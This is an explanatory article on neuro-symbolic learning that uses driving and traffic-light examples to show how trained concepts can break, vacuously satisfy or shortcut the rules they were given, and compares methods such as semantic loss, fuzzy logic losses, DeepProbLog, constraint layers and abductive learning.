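# Optimisation drift in hybrid learning: when trained concepts contradict the background knowledge they were given

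## What it means for a trained network to contradict its background knowledge

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from data, with symbolic reasoning, which derives conclusions from explicit symbols and rules. Each is meant to make up for a weakness of the other. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) describes symbolic systems as brittle when information is incomplete, and neural networks as good at learning from data but often lacking explicit reasoning. A hybrid learner therefore receives both training data and *background knowledge*, a set of logical statements that people write before training starts.

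The background knowledge uses words such as "pedestrian" and "red light", and the network has to connect these words to pixels. Researchers call this the symbol grounding problem. If training solves it badly, the network may produce outputs that break the rules, or it may satisfy every rule with concepts that do not mean what their names suggest.

### A car that must stop or go

The usual illustration comes from driving. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of the field, use a simplified version of BDD-OIA, a dataset that pairs dashcam images with driving actions. The input is one image. Three *concepts*, each true or false, describe it: pedestrian, red light and green light. The *label* is the decision, stop or go. The background knowledge is a single rule, which has the car stop exactly when there is a pedestrian or a red light:

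stop ⇔ (pedestrian ∨ red light)

Nobody can write this rule in terms of pixels, so the system works in two stages. A neural network, the *concept extractor*, turns the image into a probability for each concept. An *inference layer* then uses the rule to derive the label from the concepts. Suppose the extractor outputs 0.9 for red light, 0.2 for pedestrian and 0.1 for green light. The car may go only if red light and pedestrian are both absent. If the inference layer treats the concepts as independent, the probability that both are absent is (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.08, which leaves 0.92 for "stop".

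Training needs a measure of error, called the *loss*, which is often minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the system gave to the correct label. If the correct label here is "stop", the loss is −ln 0.92, or about 0.08. If it is "go", the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.5. The extractor contains many adjustable numbers, called weights. The *gradient* of the loss is a list of how fast the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. A *gradient step* moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this step over many passes through the whole dataset.

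The loss is computed only on the label. If the image shows a pedestrian and no traffic light, the extractor has both concepts wrong, but "stop" is correct and the loss is already close to zero. Most of the remaining correction strengthens "red light", the wrong concept, because a small increase in the red-light probability raises the probability of "stop" by 0.8 times that amount, while the same increase for pedestrian raises it by only 0.1 times. Green light gets no correction because it does not appear in the rule.

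Annotating the concepts as well as the labels, known as *concept supervision*, would remove the ambiguity, but most systems go without it because it is expensive. A record of what a driver did can supply the label, but someone has to look at each frame to annotate the concepts, and the full BDD-OIA task has 21 concepts for four possible actions. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) identifies the cost of such dense annotation as the drawback of the approach. The annotations are also not always good. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) reports that in a large set of BDD-OIA frames, the concepts needed to justify a left turn were annotated as absent.

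### Three different failures

The most obvious contradiction is an output that breaks a rule. A detector might report that the same traffic light is both red and green, or a network with a separate output for the action might report both a pedestrian and "go". *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) measures how common this is by adding logical requirements to an existing dataset of road scenes. *Spatiotemporal Event Graphs for Dynamic Scene Understanding* (2023) puts the number of requirements at 243, all of which hold in every annotated case. "A traffic light cannot be red and green at the same time" qualifies, but "pedestrians should cross at crossings" does not, because real pedestrians sometimes cross elsewhere. The predictions of six state-of-the-art models violated the requirements more than 90% of the time.

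Those six models had learned from the data alone, without the rules, so the figure is evidence that examples do not teach the rules by themselves. It does not show how well a network does when the rules are part of its training, which depends on how they are included. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes encouraging compliance from enforcing it. A penalty in the loss permits trade-offs and guarantees nothing on future inputs, whereas an explicit decision layer can reject an output that breaks a rule.

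Rule violations are easy to find because a program can check each output against the rules and count them without human annotation. Label accuracy is a much less reliable way to detect them, because a network can correctly predict "stop" while also outputting that the light is both red and green.

A low count of violations can be misleading, though, because an if-then rule is true whenever its "if" part is false. For example, a network that never reports a pedestrian cannot break the half of the driving rule that says "if there is a pedestrian, stop". This is called *vacuous satisfaction*. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, produced it in a small experiment with handwritten digits. They withheld every label for the digit 6 and instead supplied the rule that if an image turned upside down reads as a 9,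 the original is a 6. The rule was meant to teach the network to recognise sixes.

They trained one network without the rule and another with the *semantic loss*, a loss term that grows as the network's outputs become less likely to satisfy the rules. Neither network recognised any of the test images of sixes, so they could satisfy the rule only by avoiding its "if" part, which meant not reading the rotated image as a 9. The network without the rule did this in 33% of cases, and the network with the semantic loss did it in 100%. The semantic loss thus made the network comply with the rule without teaching it to recognise a 6, and accuracy over all digits fell from 88.4% to 76.1%.

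Counting violations cannot reveal vacuous satisfaction, and in this experiment the count would have looked like a success. Label accuracy may reveal it, depending on the design. If the inference layer derives "stop" from the concepts, missing a pedestrian produces "go", which is a visible error, unless some other concept fires instead. But a network that predicts the action through a separate output can get the action right on every frame without "pedestrian" ever firing.

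The hardest failure to see is one in which a concept has the wrong meaning, yet every label is right and no output breaks the rule. Suppose the concept "red light" fires for both red lights and pedestrians. The car still stops for both, as it should. This is a *reasoning shortcut*, which the 2023 paper by Marconato and colleagues defines as a distribution over concepts that reaches the highest possible likelihood on the training labels but differs from the true distribution over concepts. More training or more examples may help a network that makes ordinary mistakes, but a network at a reasoning shortcut already does as well as the loss can measure. In the driving example, the problem would persist even with a flawless rule and a training set containing every combination of pedestrians and lights, because the correct network and the faulty one give the same label on each frame.

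Neither label accuracy nor a count of violations can detect this. The same paper reports a test on the full BDD-OIA task with DeepProbLog, whose inference layer guarantees that outputs comply with the rules. Trained on labels alone, the system had an F1 score of 71.4 out of 100 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected. Concept supervision raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2, so anyone choosing between the two networks by their driving decisions would have picked the one with worse concepts.

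More recent results on the same kind of data look similar. Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, used a version of BDD-OIA with six concepts and a single stop-or-forward decision. Their variant of DeepProbLog reached a label accuracy of 0.766, against 0.770 for a network with full concept supervision. The concept F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.309 and 0.456 respectively. Even with every concept annotated, the score stayed below one half, so a good part of the error probably comes from how hard the concepts are to recognise with that network and those image features. Both networks also got nearly a quarter of the labels wrong, so neither reached the optimum that the formal definition requires. Still, the comparison shows that two networks can differ greatly in concept quality when their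 label accuracy differs by only 0.004.

The failures can also occur together. A network that labels every pedestrian "red light" never outputs "pedestrian", so it also satisfies "if there is a pedestrian, stop" vacuously.

### Names for the problem

"Optimisation drift" is a descriptive name for all these cases, in which gradient training moves a network's concepts away from the rules, or from the meanings that the rules assume. It is not a settled term, and researchers use other names. Broken rules are called constraint violations. Vacuous satisfaction has at least two names. One is "shortcut satisfaction", which appears in the title of *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (2024). The other is "implication bias", which *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2022) defines as the tendency of a rule's loss gradient to lower the "if"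 part. "Reasoning shortcut" is the established term for right labels reached through wrong concepts, although Takemura and Inoue call these cases "cognition shortcuts" and reserve "constraint satisfaction shortcuts" for the vacuous ones.

"Drift" here means how far a network's concepts are from what the people who wrote the rules had in mind. The word can mislead because it suggests that the network began with the right concepts and lost them. That does happen when training continues on a new task, but a network trained from random weights has no concepts at the start.

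Gradient training is only one of the causes. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (Xu, 2026) separates three sets of alternative solutions that a single error rate combines: those that the symmetry of the rules permits, those that the network's architecture can realise, and those that optimisation selects. In the driving example, the rule treats pedestrians and red lights identically, which makes it possible for the network to confuse them. Gradient training only determines which of the possible solutions the network learns.

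### What depends on the names being right

A reasoning shortcut does no harm in a car that only ever applies the one rule. The overview by Marconato and colleagues states that reasoning shortcuts are not an issue when the only goal is accurate labels that comply with the rules. They become a problem when anything else uses the concepts.

In the standard example, engineers put the trained concept extractor into an ambulance and change the rule so that, in an emergency, the ambulance may cross a red light but must still stop for pedestrians. A faulty extractor might *merge* the concepts, so that "red light" fires for both red lights and pedestrians and "pedestrian" never fires. Another might *swap* them, so that each fires for the other's object. Under the ordinary rule, both extractors give the correct action in all four combinations of red light and pedestrian.

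| On the road | Correct action, ordinary driving | Correct action, emergency | Merged concepts, emergency | Swapped concepts, emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | go | go | go | go |
| Red light only | stop | go | go | stop |
| Pedestrian only | stop | stop | **go** | **go** |
| Both | stop | stop | **go** | stop |

Both ambulances drive at a pedestrian who is crossing where there is no red light, and the one with swapped concepts also waits at empty junctions. The new rule is correct, and no test on ordinary driving would have revealed the error. As Xu puts it, the error "surfaces only later, on downstream tasks that reuse the concepts".

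In a less dramatic example of reuse than the ambulance, engineers could continue training the same extractor on a task that adds stop signs and the rule that the car must stop for them. The extractor may then equate stop signs with "red light", a concept that was already corrupt.

The system's explanations also become misleading. Hybrid systems are attractive partly because a person can trace a decision back to the concepts behind it and correct a concept that is wrong. When the faulty car stops for a pedestrian, the trace gives a red light as the reason. This accurately describes the computation, since the inference layer did derive "stop" from "red light", but it is false as a description of the scene. An engineer who relied on it to investigate an incident would look for the fault in the wrong place.

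Formal verification, the use of automated reasoning to prove properties of a network, depends even more heavily on the names. An engineer might want to prove that the car always stops when there is a pedestrian on the road. "Pedestrian" has no definition in terms of pixels, so the verifier takes the definition from a trained concept extractor. According to Marra and colleagues, such a proof guarantees what the user wanted only if the formal specification captures the requirement and the model's computations respect the specified meaning of the symbols. Under the ordinary rule, the proof would succeed with either faulty extractor. With swapped concepts, it would show that the car stops at red lights. With merged concepts, it would succeed because "pedestrian" never fires, and would show nothing about how the car behaves.

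## Choosing how the rules act on the network

After writing the rules for a hybrid learner, a designer must decide where in the system they act. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve et al., 2025) illustrates the choice with an alarm that must sound when there is a burglary or an earthquake. The designer can train three networks, for alarm, burglary and earthquake, and add a loss term that grows when their outputs conflict, or train networks for burglary and earthquake only and compute the alarm from those two. A computed alarm always agrees with the other outputs, whereas a separately predicted one may contradict them on a new input, even if it never did so in training.

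A smaller case allows a comparison of the methods by arithmetic. A camera looks at a single traffic light, and the rule forbids red and green at the same time. For one image the network outputs p(red) = 0.7 and p(green) = 0.6. If the two are independent, there are four possible cases:

| Lamps lit | Probability | Allowed by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Red and green | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | no |
| Red only | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | yes |
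| Green only | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | yes |
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | yes |

The probability of breaking the rule is 0.42, and the allowed cases add up to 0.58. A system that reports every concept with a probability above 0.5 will report both colours.

### Semantic loss

The semantic loss turns the 0.58 into a penalty. Its general form is

semantic loss = −ln Σ P(x), summed over every assignment x that satisfies the rule

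An assignment x fixes each concept as true or false, and P(x) is the product of pᵢ for each concept that x makes true and 1 − pᵢ for each concept that x makes false. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.58 = 0.545. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, derived this loss formula from a list of axioms and proved that it is the only function, up to a constant factor, that satisfies them all. One axiom requires that a stricter rule never has a lower loss. Another requires that a rule consisting of a single concept, such as "red", acts like the label "red" in ordinary training. In this sense, a rule is a partial label that excludes some answers without picking one.

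The designer adds the weighted penalty to the ordinary loss, and the penalty's gradient passes directly into the network's outputs. For the traffic light, the penalty is −ln(1 − p(red) × p(green)). Its derivative is 0.6/0.58 = 1.03 with respect to p(red) and 0.7/0.58 = 1.21 with respect to p(green). A gradient step therefore lowers both probabilities, and lowers p(green) more because red is currently more likely.

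Van Krieken (2024), in *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems*, uses the same conflict to show how derivatives can correct a network, and describes the resulting grounding of the symbols as "(hopefully) improved". The hedge is warranted because the derivatives depend only on the two probabilities and not on the image. If the lamp is green, the step still lowers the probability of green more than that of red. Only the labels, or what the network has learned from other images, can correct that.

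The penalty does not need labels, so it can also use unlabelled data. Xu and colleagues trained a network on images of handwritten digits, only 100 of them labelled, and penalised it for breaking the rule that each image shows exactly one digit. The penalty raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. When every image had a label, it made almost no difference, since a network that fits all the labels already satisfies the rule.

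After training, the network predicts without the rule, which takes little compute but does not guarantee that its predictions obey the rule. The penalty also differs from a violation count. With p(red) = 0.95 and p(green) = 0.45, the loss is 0.558, higher than before, yet the system reports only red and so complies. If the loss on an image is below −ln 0.75 = 0.288, the two probabilities cannot both exceed one half for that image, but a low loss on the training images does not guarantee this for new images.

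Xu and colleagues measured the remaining violations on a harder problem. A network received a four-by-four grid with some connections missing and had to mark the connections that form the shortest path between two points. The rule required only that the marked connections form a path between those points. Adding the penalty raised the share of valid paths among outputs on test grids from 7% to 70%. This is a large improvement for one added term, but 30% of the outputs still broke a rule that had been part of training throughout.

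The sum takes the most computation. With n concepts there are 2ⁿ assignments, and adding up the probabilities of those that satisfy a formula, a problem known as weighted model counting, is intractable in the worst case. Implementations therefore rewrite the rule before training as a circuit of "and" and "or" gates in which the inputs of each "or" gate exclude one another and the inputs of each "and" gate share no concepts. Replacing "or" with addition and "and" with multiplication then gives the exact probability, and computing the loss and its gradient takes time proportional to the circuit's size. The circuit stays small for some rules, but for others it is hard even to build. Only training uses the circuit, so the designer can discard it afterwards.

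The formula also assumes that the concepts are independent given the image, and researchers disagree about whether this is harmful. The loss for the traffic light reaches zero only if the probability of red or of green is zero. If glare hides the colour and the evidence supports red and green equally, outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 would express this uncertainty. But they also imply a 0.25 chance that the light is both red and green, so training penalises them and favours a definite answer that the evidence does not justify.

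Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, argue that the bias arises when the loss uses only examples that satisfy the rule, and not because of the independence assumption. In their experiment, pairs of handwritten digits stood for traffic lights, with a one for a lit lamp and a zero for a dark lamp. They did not observe the bias when the training set included pairs with both lamps lit, labelled as violations. This is convincing for data that include violations, but background knowledge usually consists of rules that the data never break, as in ROAD-R. The concern remains in those cases because the designer has no violations to train on.

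### Fuzzy losses

Fuzzy logic avoids the sum over assignments. It treats each network output as a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and replaces every logical connective with an arithmetic operation. The best-known system of this kind is Logic Tensor Networks. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, recommend the product operators:

- not a: 1 − a
- a and b: ab
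- a or b: a + b − ab
- if a then b: 1 − a + ab

Other families define "and" differently. The Łukasiewicz family uses max(a + b − 1, 0), and the Gödel family uses min(a, b). For the traffic light, the truth of "red and green" is 0.42 with the product operator, 0.3 with Łukasiewicz and 0.6 with Gödel.

These operators also produce different gradients. If the loss is the truth of "red and green", the product operator has a derivative of 0.6 for red and 0.7 for green, so training lowers both. The Łukasiewicz operator lowers both equally, but only until the two values add up to 1, after which the gradient is zero. The Gödel operator passes the whole gradient to the smaller value, green, and nothing to red. So the choice of operator partly determines which concept's value training lowers. Users still make this choice by hand in current software such as *sLTN* (2026), an extension of Logic Tensor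 Networks in which they assign an operator to each connective.

A rule about all images also needs an operator that combines the truth values of the individual images. Badreddine and colleagues use

truth of "for all" = 1 − (average of (1 − aᵢ)ᵖ)^(1/p)

where aᵢ is the truth of the rule on image i, and p is a number that the designer chooses. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p grows it approaches the minimum. If the traffic-light rule has truth 0.58, 0.95 and 1 on three images, the result is 0.84 for p = 1 and 0.76 for p = 2. A higher p puts more emphasis on the worst violations, and also on mislabelled images. The training loss is 1 minus the combined truth of all the rules. Several of these operators have gradients that vanish or explode at extreme values, so Badreddine and colleagues shift the inputs slightly away from 0 and 1.

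The method is attractive mainly because it requires little computation. Evaluating a formula takes one operation per connective, so the computation grows with the length of the formula and not with the number of assignments. The method also directly handles statements about "all" or "some" objects in a dataset.

Logic Tensor Networks also use the rules at test time. According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, these networks first take the most probable concepts and then choose the label that best satisfies the rules. This does not guarantee that the output satisfies the rules, because the concepts may already conflict. In the traffic-light case, the most probable concepts are red and green together, so no label can satisfy the rules.

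### Why the wording of a rule can change a fuzzy loss

In ordinary logic, "not both red and green" has the same meaning as a list of the three allowed cases: red without green, green without red, or neither. Fuzzy operators can give the two versions different truth values:

| Method | "Red and green" | "Not both" | The three allowed cases joined by "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
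| Łukasiewicz | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Gödel | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Probability | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The difference arises because a fuzzy operator receives only numbers, not the concepts behind them. The product version of "or" subtracts an overlap between its inputs, which would be right if they were independent. But only one of the three allowed cases can be true at a time, so they have no overlap, and the subtraction wrongly lowers the result from 0.58 to 0.48. Similarly, "red and red" has a product truth of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, although it means the same as "red", which has a truth of 0.7.

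The Gödel operators give consistent results in this example, and Badreddine and colleagues note that minimum and maximum are the only pair that obeys the distributive law of ordinary logic. They still differ from ordinary logic, in which "red or not red" is always true, because its Gödel truth here is max(0.7, 0.3) = 0.7.

Probabilistic logic avoids the problem because it adds up the probabilities of the complete assignments that satisfy a formula, rather than combining the truth values of its sub-formulas. Equivalent formulas are satisfied by the same assignments, so their sums are equal. Xu and colleagues prove this property for the semantic loss. The circuit described earlier preserves it because the inputs of each "or" gate exclude one another, which makes it correct to add their probabilities.

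Badreddine and colleagues give an example with three objects. A condition has truth values of 0, 1 and 1 for them, and a property has truth values of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8. "For every object, if the condition holds, the property holds" has an average truth of (1 + 0.7 + 0.8)/3 = 0.833. "For every object that meets the condition, the property holds" has an average of (0.7 + 0.8)/2 = 0.75. The if-then version is higher because the object that doesn't meet the condition satisfies it vacuously and contributes a truth value of 1.

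The wording of a rule can also remove the training signal altogether. For comparison with their own method, Xu and colleagues wrote the rule "exactly one class is true" in two fuzzy versions. One had a truth of 1 whatever the network predicted. The other stayed within 0.01 of 1, and tuning did not make it useful. The Łukasiewicz operators show how this can happen. If red and green are both 0.5, "red or green" and "not both" each have truth 1. The rule "exactly one lamp is lit" then counts as fully satisfied even though the network is uncertain about both lamps and the probability that exactly one is lit is only 0.5.

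Fuzzy losses are still useful despite both problems. When no small circuit exists for the rules, a fuzzy loss may be the only practical option, and the user can test several versions of each rule. But an engineer who rewrites a rule only to make it easier to read may unintentionally change the training, and a high satisfaction score may not correspond to any definite set of concepts that obeys the rule. The exact probability is the safer choice when it is feasible to compute.

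### Probabilistic inference layers

DeepProbLog uses the rules to compute the label, as in the alarm example. It extends ProbLog, a programming language in which facts have probabilities, by letting neural networks supply those probabilities. In simplified form, the probability of a label y for an image is

P(y) = Σ P(c), summed over every set of concepts c that yields y under the rules

In the main example of Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, the input is two images of handwritten digits and the label is their sum. Nobody labels the individual digits. Suppose the label is 1. The system works as follows:

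1. It selects the parts of the program that matter for this label. Only the digits 0 and 1 can add up to 1, so it drops the others.
2. It runs the network on both images. The first image is a 0 with probability 0.8 and a 1 with probability 0.1. For the second image the values are 0.2 and 0.6.
3. It rewrites the program as a logical formula: either the first digit is 0 and the second is 1, or the reverse.
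4. It compiles the formula into a circuit of the kind that the semantic loss uses, and evaluates it: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.50.

The loss is −ln 0.50, and its gradient reaches the network through the circuit by the chain rule. To find the derivative of the loss with respect to a weight, we take each network output and multiply the derivative of the loss with respect to P(y), the derivative of P(y) with respect to that output, and the derivative of that output with respect to the weight, then add up the products. The rules affect the gradient through the middle factor. Raising the probability that the first image is a 0 raises P(y) by 0.6 times as much, compared with only 0.2 times for a 1. As in the driving example, training strengthens the reading the network already favours, whether or not it is correct.

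For a labelled example, DeepProbLog's loss is the same as a semantic loss in which the rule has the correct label filled in. Marconato and colleagues report that, at the optimum, both methods yield concept extractors that comply with the rules. At test time, DeepProbLog still derives the label from the concepts, so a label that conflicts with the rules has zero probability. A network trained with the semantic loss predicts the label directly and may predict one that the rules forbid, but DeepProbLog needs its program and circuits for every prediction.

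*A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) contrasts the semantic loss, which is limited to statements about a fixed list of concepts, with DeepProbLog's first-order logic, in which one rule can cover any number of objects. A DeepProbLog program that adds single digits can therefore be extended to longer numbers without further training of the digit network.

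The guarantee covers only what the program states. The rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" does not forbid red and green together. A program with only this rule and separate networks for the two colours would leave a probability of 0.42 on that impossible combination, and would still derive "stop" from it. A simple remedy in DeepProbLog is to make the lamp's state a single concept with the values red, green and off. The network then distributes a total probability of 1 over the three values, as it does over the ten digits, so no separate rule is needed. This works well for simple exclusions, but a requirement such as "these connections form a path" does not reduce to a short list of values.

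### Constraint layers

A constraint layer handles such requirements by removing the forbidden outputs and rescaling the rest. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, define their version, the Semantic Probabilistic Layer, as

p(y) = q(y) × c(y) / Z

where q(y) is the probability of output y before the rules apply, c(y) is 1 if y satisfies them and 0 otherwise, and Z is the total probability of all the allowed outputs. In the traffic-light case Z is 0.58. The layer gives 0.28/0.58 = 0.483 for red only, 0.18/0.58 = 0.310 for green only, 0.12/0.58 = 0.207 for neither, and zero for both. The system then reports the most probable case, red only.

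The layer is also part of the network during training, and the gradient passes through it. Suppose an annotator has marked the image "red only". Without rules, the loss is −ln 0.28 = 1.273. With the layer, it is −ln(0.28/0.58) = 1.273 − 0.545. The layer therefore subtracts the same 0.545 that the semantic loss adds as a penalty. In the table below, a negative derivative means that a gradient step raises the probability.

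| Method | Loss | Derivative for red | Derivative for green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label alone | 1.273 | −1.43 | +2.50 |
| Label plus semantic loss, weight 1 | 1.818 | −0.39 | +3.71 |
| Constraint layer | 0.728 | −2.46 | +1.29 |

All three raise red and lower green. The semantic loss mostly cancels the increase in red, since lowering either colour helps satisfy the rule. The layer strengthens that increase but lowers green less, because it removes the forbidden case anyway.

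The outputs below the layer may therefore still break the rule. With raw probabilities of 0.999 for red and 0.9 for green, the layer gives "red only" a probability of 0.99, so the loss is almost zero. If an engineer removed the layer after training to save computation, the network would output both colours. Engineers reusing the concept outputs elsewhere should take them from above the layer, or check separately that the raw ones are usable.

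The rescaling also helps with the image in which glare hides the colour. Raw outputs of 0.99 and 0.99 become 0.4975 for red only, 0.4975 for green only and 0.005 for neither, so the layer can express an even choice between the colours. Ahmed and colleagues replace the independent outputs with a probabilistic circuit, which can also represent dependencies between concepts beyond those the rules state.

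They compared the layer with a plain network and with the semantic loss on three tasks. The first was the grid problem of Xu and colleagues. In the second, the network received a person's ranking of six types of sushi and had to predict their ranking of four more. In the third, it had to find the route with the lowest total weight across a map from the video game Warcraft II. The values are percentages of test cases.

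| Task | Measure | No rules | Semantic loss | Constraint layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid path | Valid output | 7.0 | 75.2 | 100 |
| Grid path | Entirely correct | 5.6 | 28.5 | 37.6 |
| Sushi ranking | Valid output | 2.7 | 69.8 | 100 |
| Sushi ranking | Entirely correct | 1.0 | 15.0 | 20.8 |
| Warcraft route | Valid output | 56.9 | 61.2 | 100 |
| Warcraft route | Entirely correct | 55.0 | 59.4 | 78.2 |

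The 100% values follow from the design and would be the same for an untrained network. The gains in correct outputs are empirical, and they suggest that the guarantee does not have to reduce accuracy. Part of the gain probably comes from the richer probability model and not from the rules, since Ahmed and colleagues attribute the advantage on the first two tasks to that model. A penalty can also come close to full compliance on some tasks. An improved version of the semantic loss, with a term that discourages undecided outputs, reached 91.6% valid grid paths and 96.0% valid rankings.

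The time for one exact evaluation grows with the product of the sizes of the circuits for q and for the rules. This requires the two circuits to divide up the concepts in compatible ways. Finding the most probable output exactly requires a further condition on the circuits. Where that condition fails, Ahmed and colleagues use an approximation.

Other constraint layers accept fewer kinds of rules. MultiplexNet requires the rules as a list of allowed cases joined by "or", and for the path problems that list would have trillions of entries. Fuzzy layers are another group, and Marconato and colleagues mention CCN+ as one whose outputs always comply with the rules. If red is at 0.7 and green at 0.6, for example, a fuzzy layer could cap green at 1 minus red. Green would fall to 0.3, and the system would report only red. If the layer instead capped red at 1 minus green, red would fall to 0.4 and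 the system would report only green. Both results obey the rule, so the guarantee does not determine which colour the system reports.

### Abductive learning

Abductive learning works backwards from the label. "Abduction" is reasoning from an observation to an explanation for it, and here the observation is the correct label and the explanation is a set of concepts. For each training example, the system takes the network's most probable concepts and looks for the nearest set of concepts that yields the correct label under the rules:

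ĉ = the c′ closest to the predicted concepts, such that c′ and the label y satisfy the rules

It then treats ĉ as if an annotator had supplied it, and trains the network on these *pseudo-labels* with the ordinary loss.

In the traffic light example with the driving rule added, the network predicts both red and green, and no pedestrian. If the correct label is "stop", removing green gives a consistent explanation with one change, so the pseudo-label is "red only". If the label is "go", removing red is the smallest change, so the pseudo-label is "green only". The gradient comes from comparing the network's outputs with the pseudo-label, and none of it passes through the rules. The reasoning step can therefore be any program that searches for explanations, without fuzzy operators or a sum over assignments.

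The drawbacks of abductive learning are that it must run a search for every training example and commit to one correction even where the evidence may be ambiguous. If the network detects nothing and the label is "stop", adding a pedestrian and adding a red light are equally small changes. Abductive learning picks one, depending on how the designer measures distance, and trains on it as though it were certain, whereas DeepProbLog would divide the correction between them according to their current probabilities. Marconato and colleagues note that both abductive learning and Logic Tensor Networks tend to be more prone to local minima, which are solutions that no small step can improve although better ones exist.

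At test time the network predicts the concepts and the rules derive the label from them, so the label complies with the rules. There is no label to search from at this stage, so if the predicted concepts contradict each other, as red and green do here, the system needs an extra step to replace them with a consistent set.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) extend the discrete approach to the learner itself in *Learning Subject to Constraints via Abstract Gradient Descent*. They treat logical formulas as functions and optimise them with a discrete counterpart of gradient descent. Their symbolic network has 8,542 parameters and recognises handwritten digits, a much simpler task than interpreting dashcam images.

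### What a guarantee by construction is worth

The methods differ most in what remains of the rules after training:

| Method | Where the gradient comes from | Rules at test time | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic loss | Penalty on the outputs | none | none | circuit during training |
| Logic Tensor Networks | Fuzzy truth of the rules | choose the label | none if the concepts conflict | choice of operators and wording |
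| DeepProbLog | Probability of the label, through the circuit | derive the label | label follows from the rules | circuits for every prediction |
| Semantic Probabilistic Layer | Rescaled probability of the correct output | remove forbidden outputs | every output complies | circuit for every prediction |
| Abductive learning | Pseudo-labels | derive the label | label follows from the rules | search for every training example |

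The argument for enforcing rules in the architecture is that a penalty is only as effective as the training. The network learns to follow the rules on images like those in the training set and is most likely to break them on unfamiliar images, where an engineer most wants them to hold. A constraint layer's output satisfies the rules on every input, even a corrupted one, whatever the network's weights are. A method that still produced invalid routes on 38.8% of the Warcraft maps is not an adequate safeguard if a single violation could cause an accident.

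A penalty also adds no computation at prediction time, which matters in a car with limited hardware, and it tolerates rules that are only usually true, whereas a layer gives every exception a probability of zero. For example, if a junction has a red signal for turning traffic and a green one for traffic going straight on, a rule that "red" and "green" cannot both appear in an image would prevent the layer from outputting the correct description.

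Even with a perfect rule, the layer guarantees only that its output is consistent with that rule. If the lamp in the example is green, the layer still reports "red only", with a probability of 0.483. This satisfies the rule but makes the car stop at a green light. On the Warcraft maps, every route from the layer was valid, but 21.8% were not the route in the answer key. Many of those were nearly as good, so the errors did little harm, unlike a wrong colour at a junction.

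A layer can also hide contradictory predictions. Before the rescaling, a monitor could detect the contradiction between the outputs 0.7 and 0.6 for this image. Afterwards, the output looks like an ordinary prediction of red. To keep such contradictions detectable, the designer can record the probability that the layer removed, 0.42 in this case, and send images with high values to a person for review.

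None of these methods gives the concepts their intended meaning. Marconato and colleagues point out that semantic loss, Logic Tensor Networks, DeepProbLog and abductive learning all agree with ordinary logic once the network predicts its concepts with certainty. If an extractor classifies every pedestrian as a "red light" with certainty, all four accept the label "stop", and a constraint layer also lets the output through.

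## Checking whether the rules and labels determine the concepts

All the methods above allow an extractor to classify every pedestrian as a "red light" with high confidence, so switching methods doesn't remove the problem. The problem can arise when the rules and the training labels leave more than one possible meaning for a concept. A designer can often check for this before training, because it depends on the rules, which combinations of concepts occur in the data, and what the network can represent.

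### Turning the definition into a count

Marconato and colleagues (2023) define a reasoning shortcut as a concept distribution p(C | X) that maximises the likelihood of the training labels but differs from the true distribution p*(G | X). Here X is the input, C the predicted concepts and G the true ones.

To count shortcuts, it helps to begin with extractors that are always certain and that treat all images with the same true concepts alike. Such an extractor amounts to a lookup table α, which gives the predicted concepts α(g) for each combination g of true concepts. If β(g) is the label that the rules derive from g, the table fits every training label when

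β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g that occurs in the training data

The correct table leaves every g unchanged and always passes this test, so the number of shortcuts is the number of tables that pass, minus one. The count assumes that the rules are correct, that the image determines the true concepts, and that the true concepts determine the label. A frame in which a van hides a pedestrian would violate the second assumption.

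If the training data contain every combination and the network can learn any table, no search is necessary. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, derive a formula from the fact that a combination with label y can go to any combination with the same label. If n_y combinations have label y, then

number of label-preserving maps = product over all labels y of (n_y)^(n_y)

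In the driving example, pedestrian and red light have four combinations, of which one gives "go" and three give "stop". There are therefore 1¹ × 3³ = 27 maps, of which 26 are wrong. The merged and swapped extractors in the ambulance example are two of the 26. Adding the concept "green light", which the rule never mentions, raises the number of maps to 2² × 6⁶ = 186,624. The formula gives 1 only if each label comes from exactly one combination, which is rare because most tasks have far more concept combinations than labels.

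### XOR: sixteen maps, fifteen of them wrong

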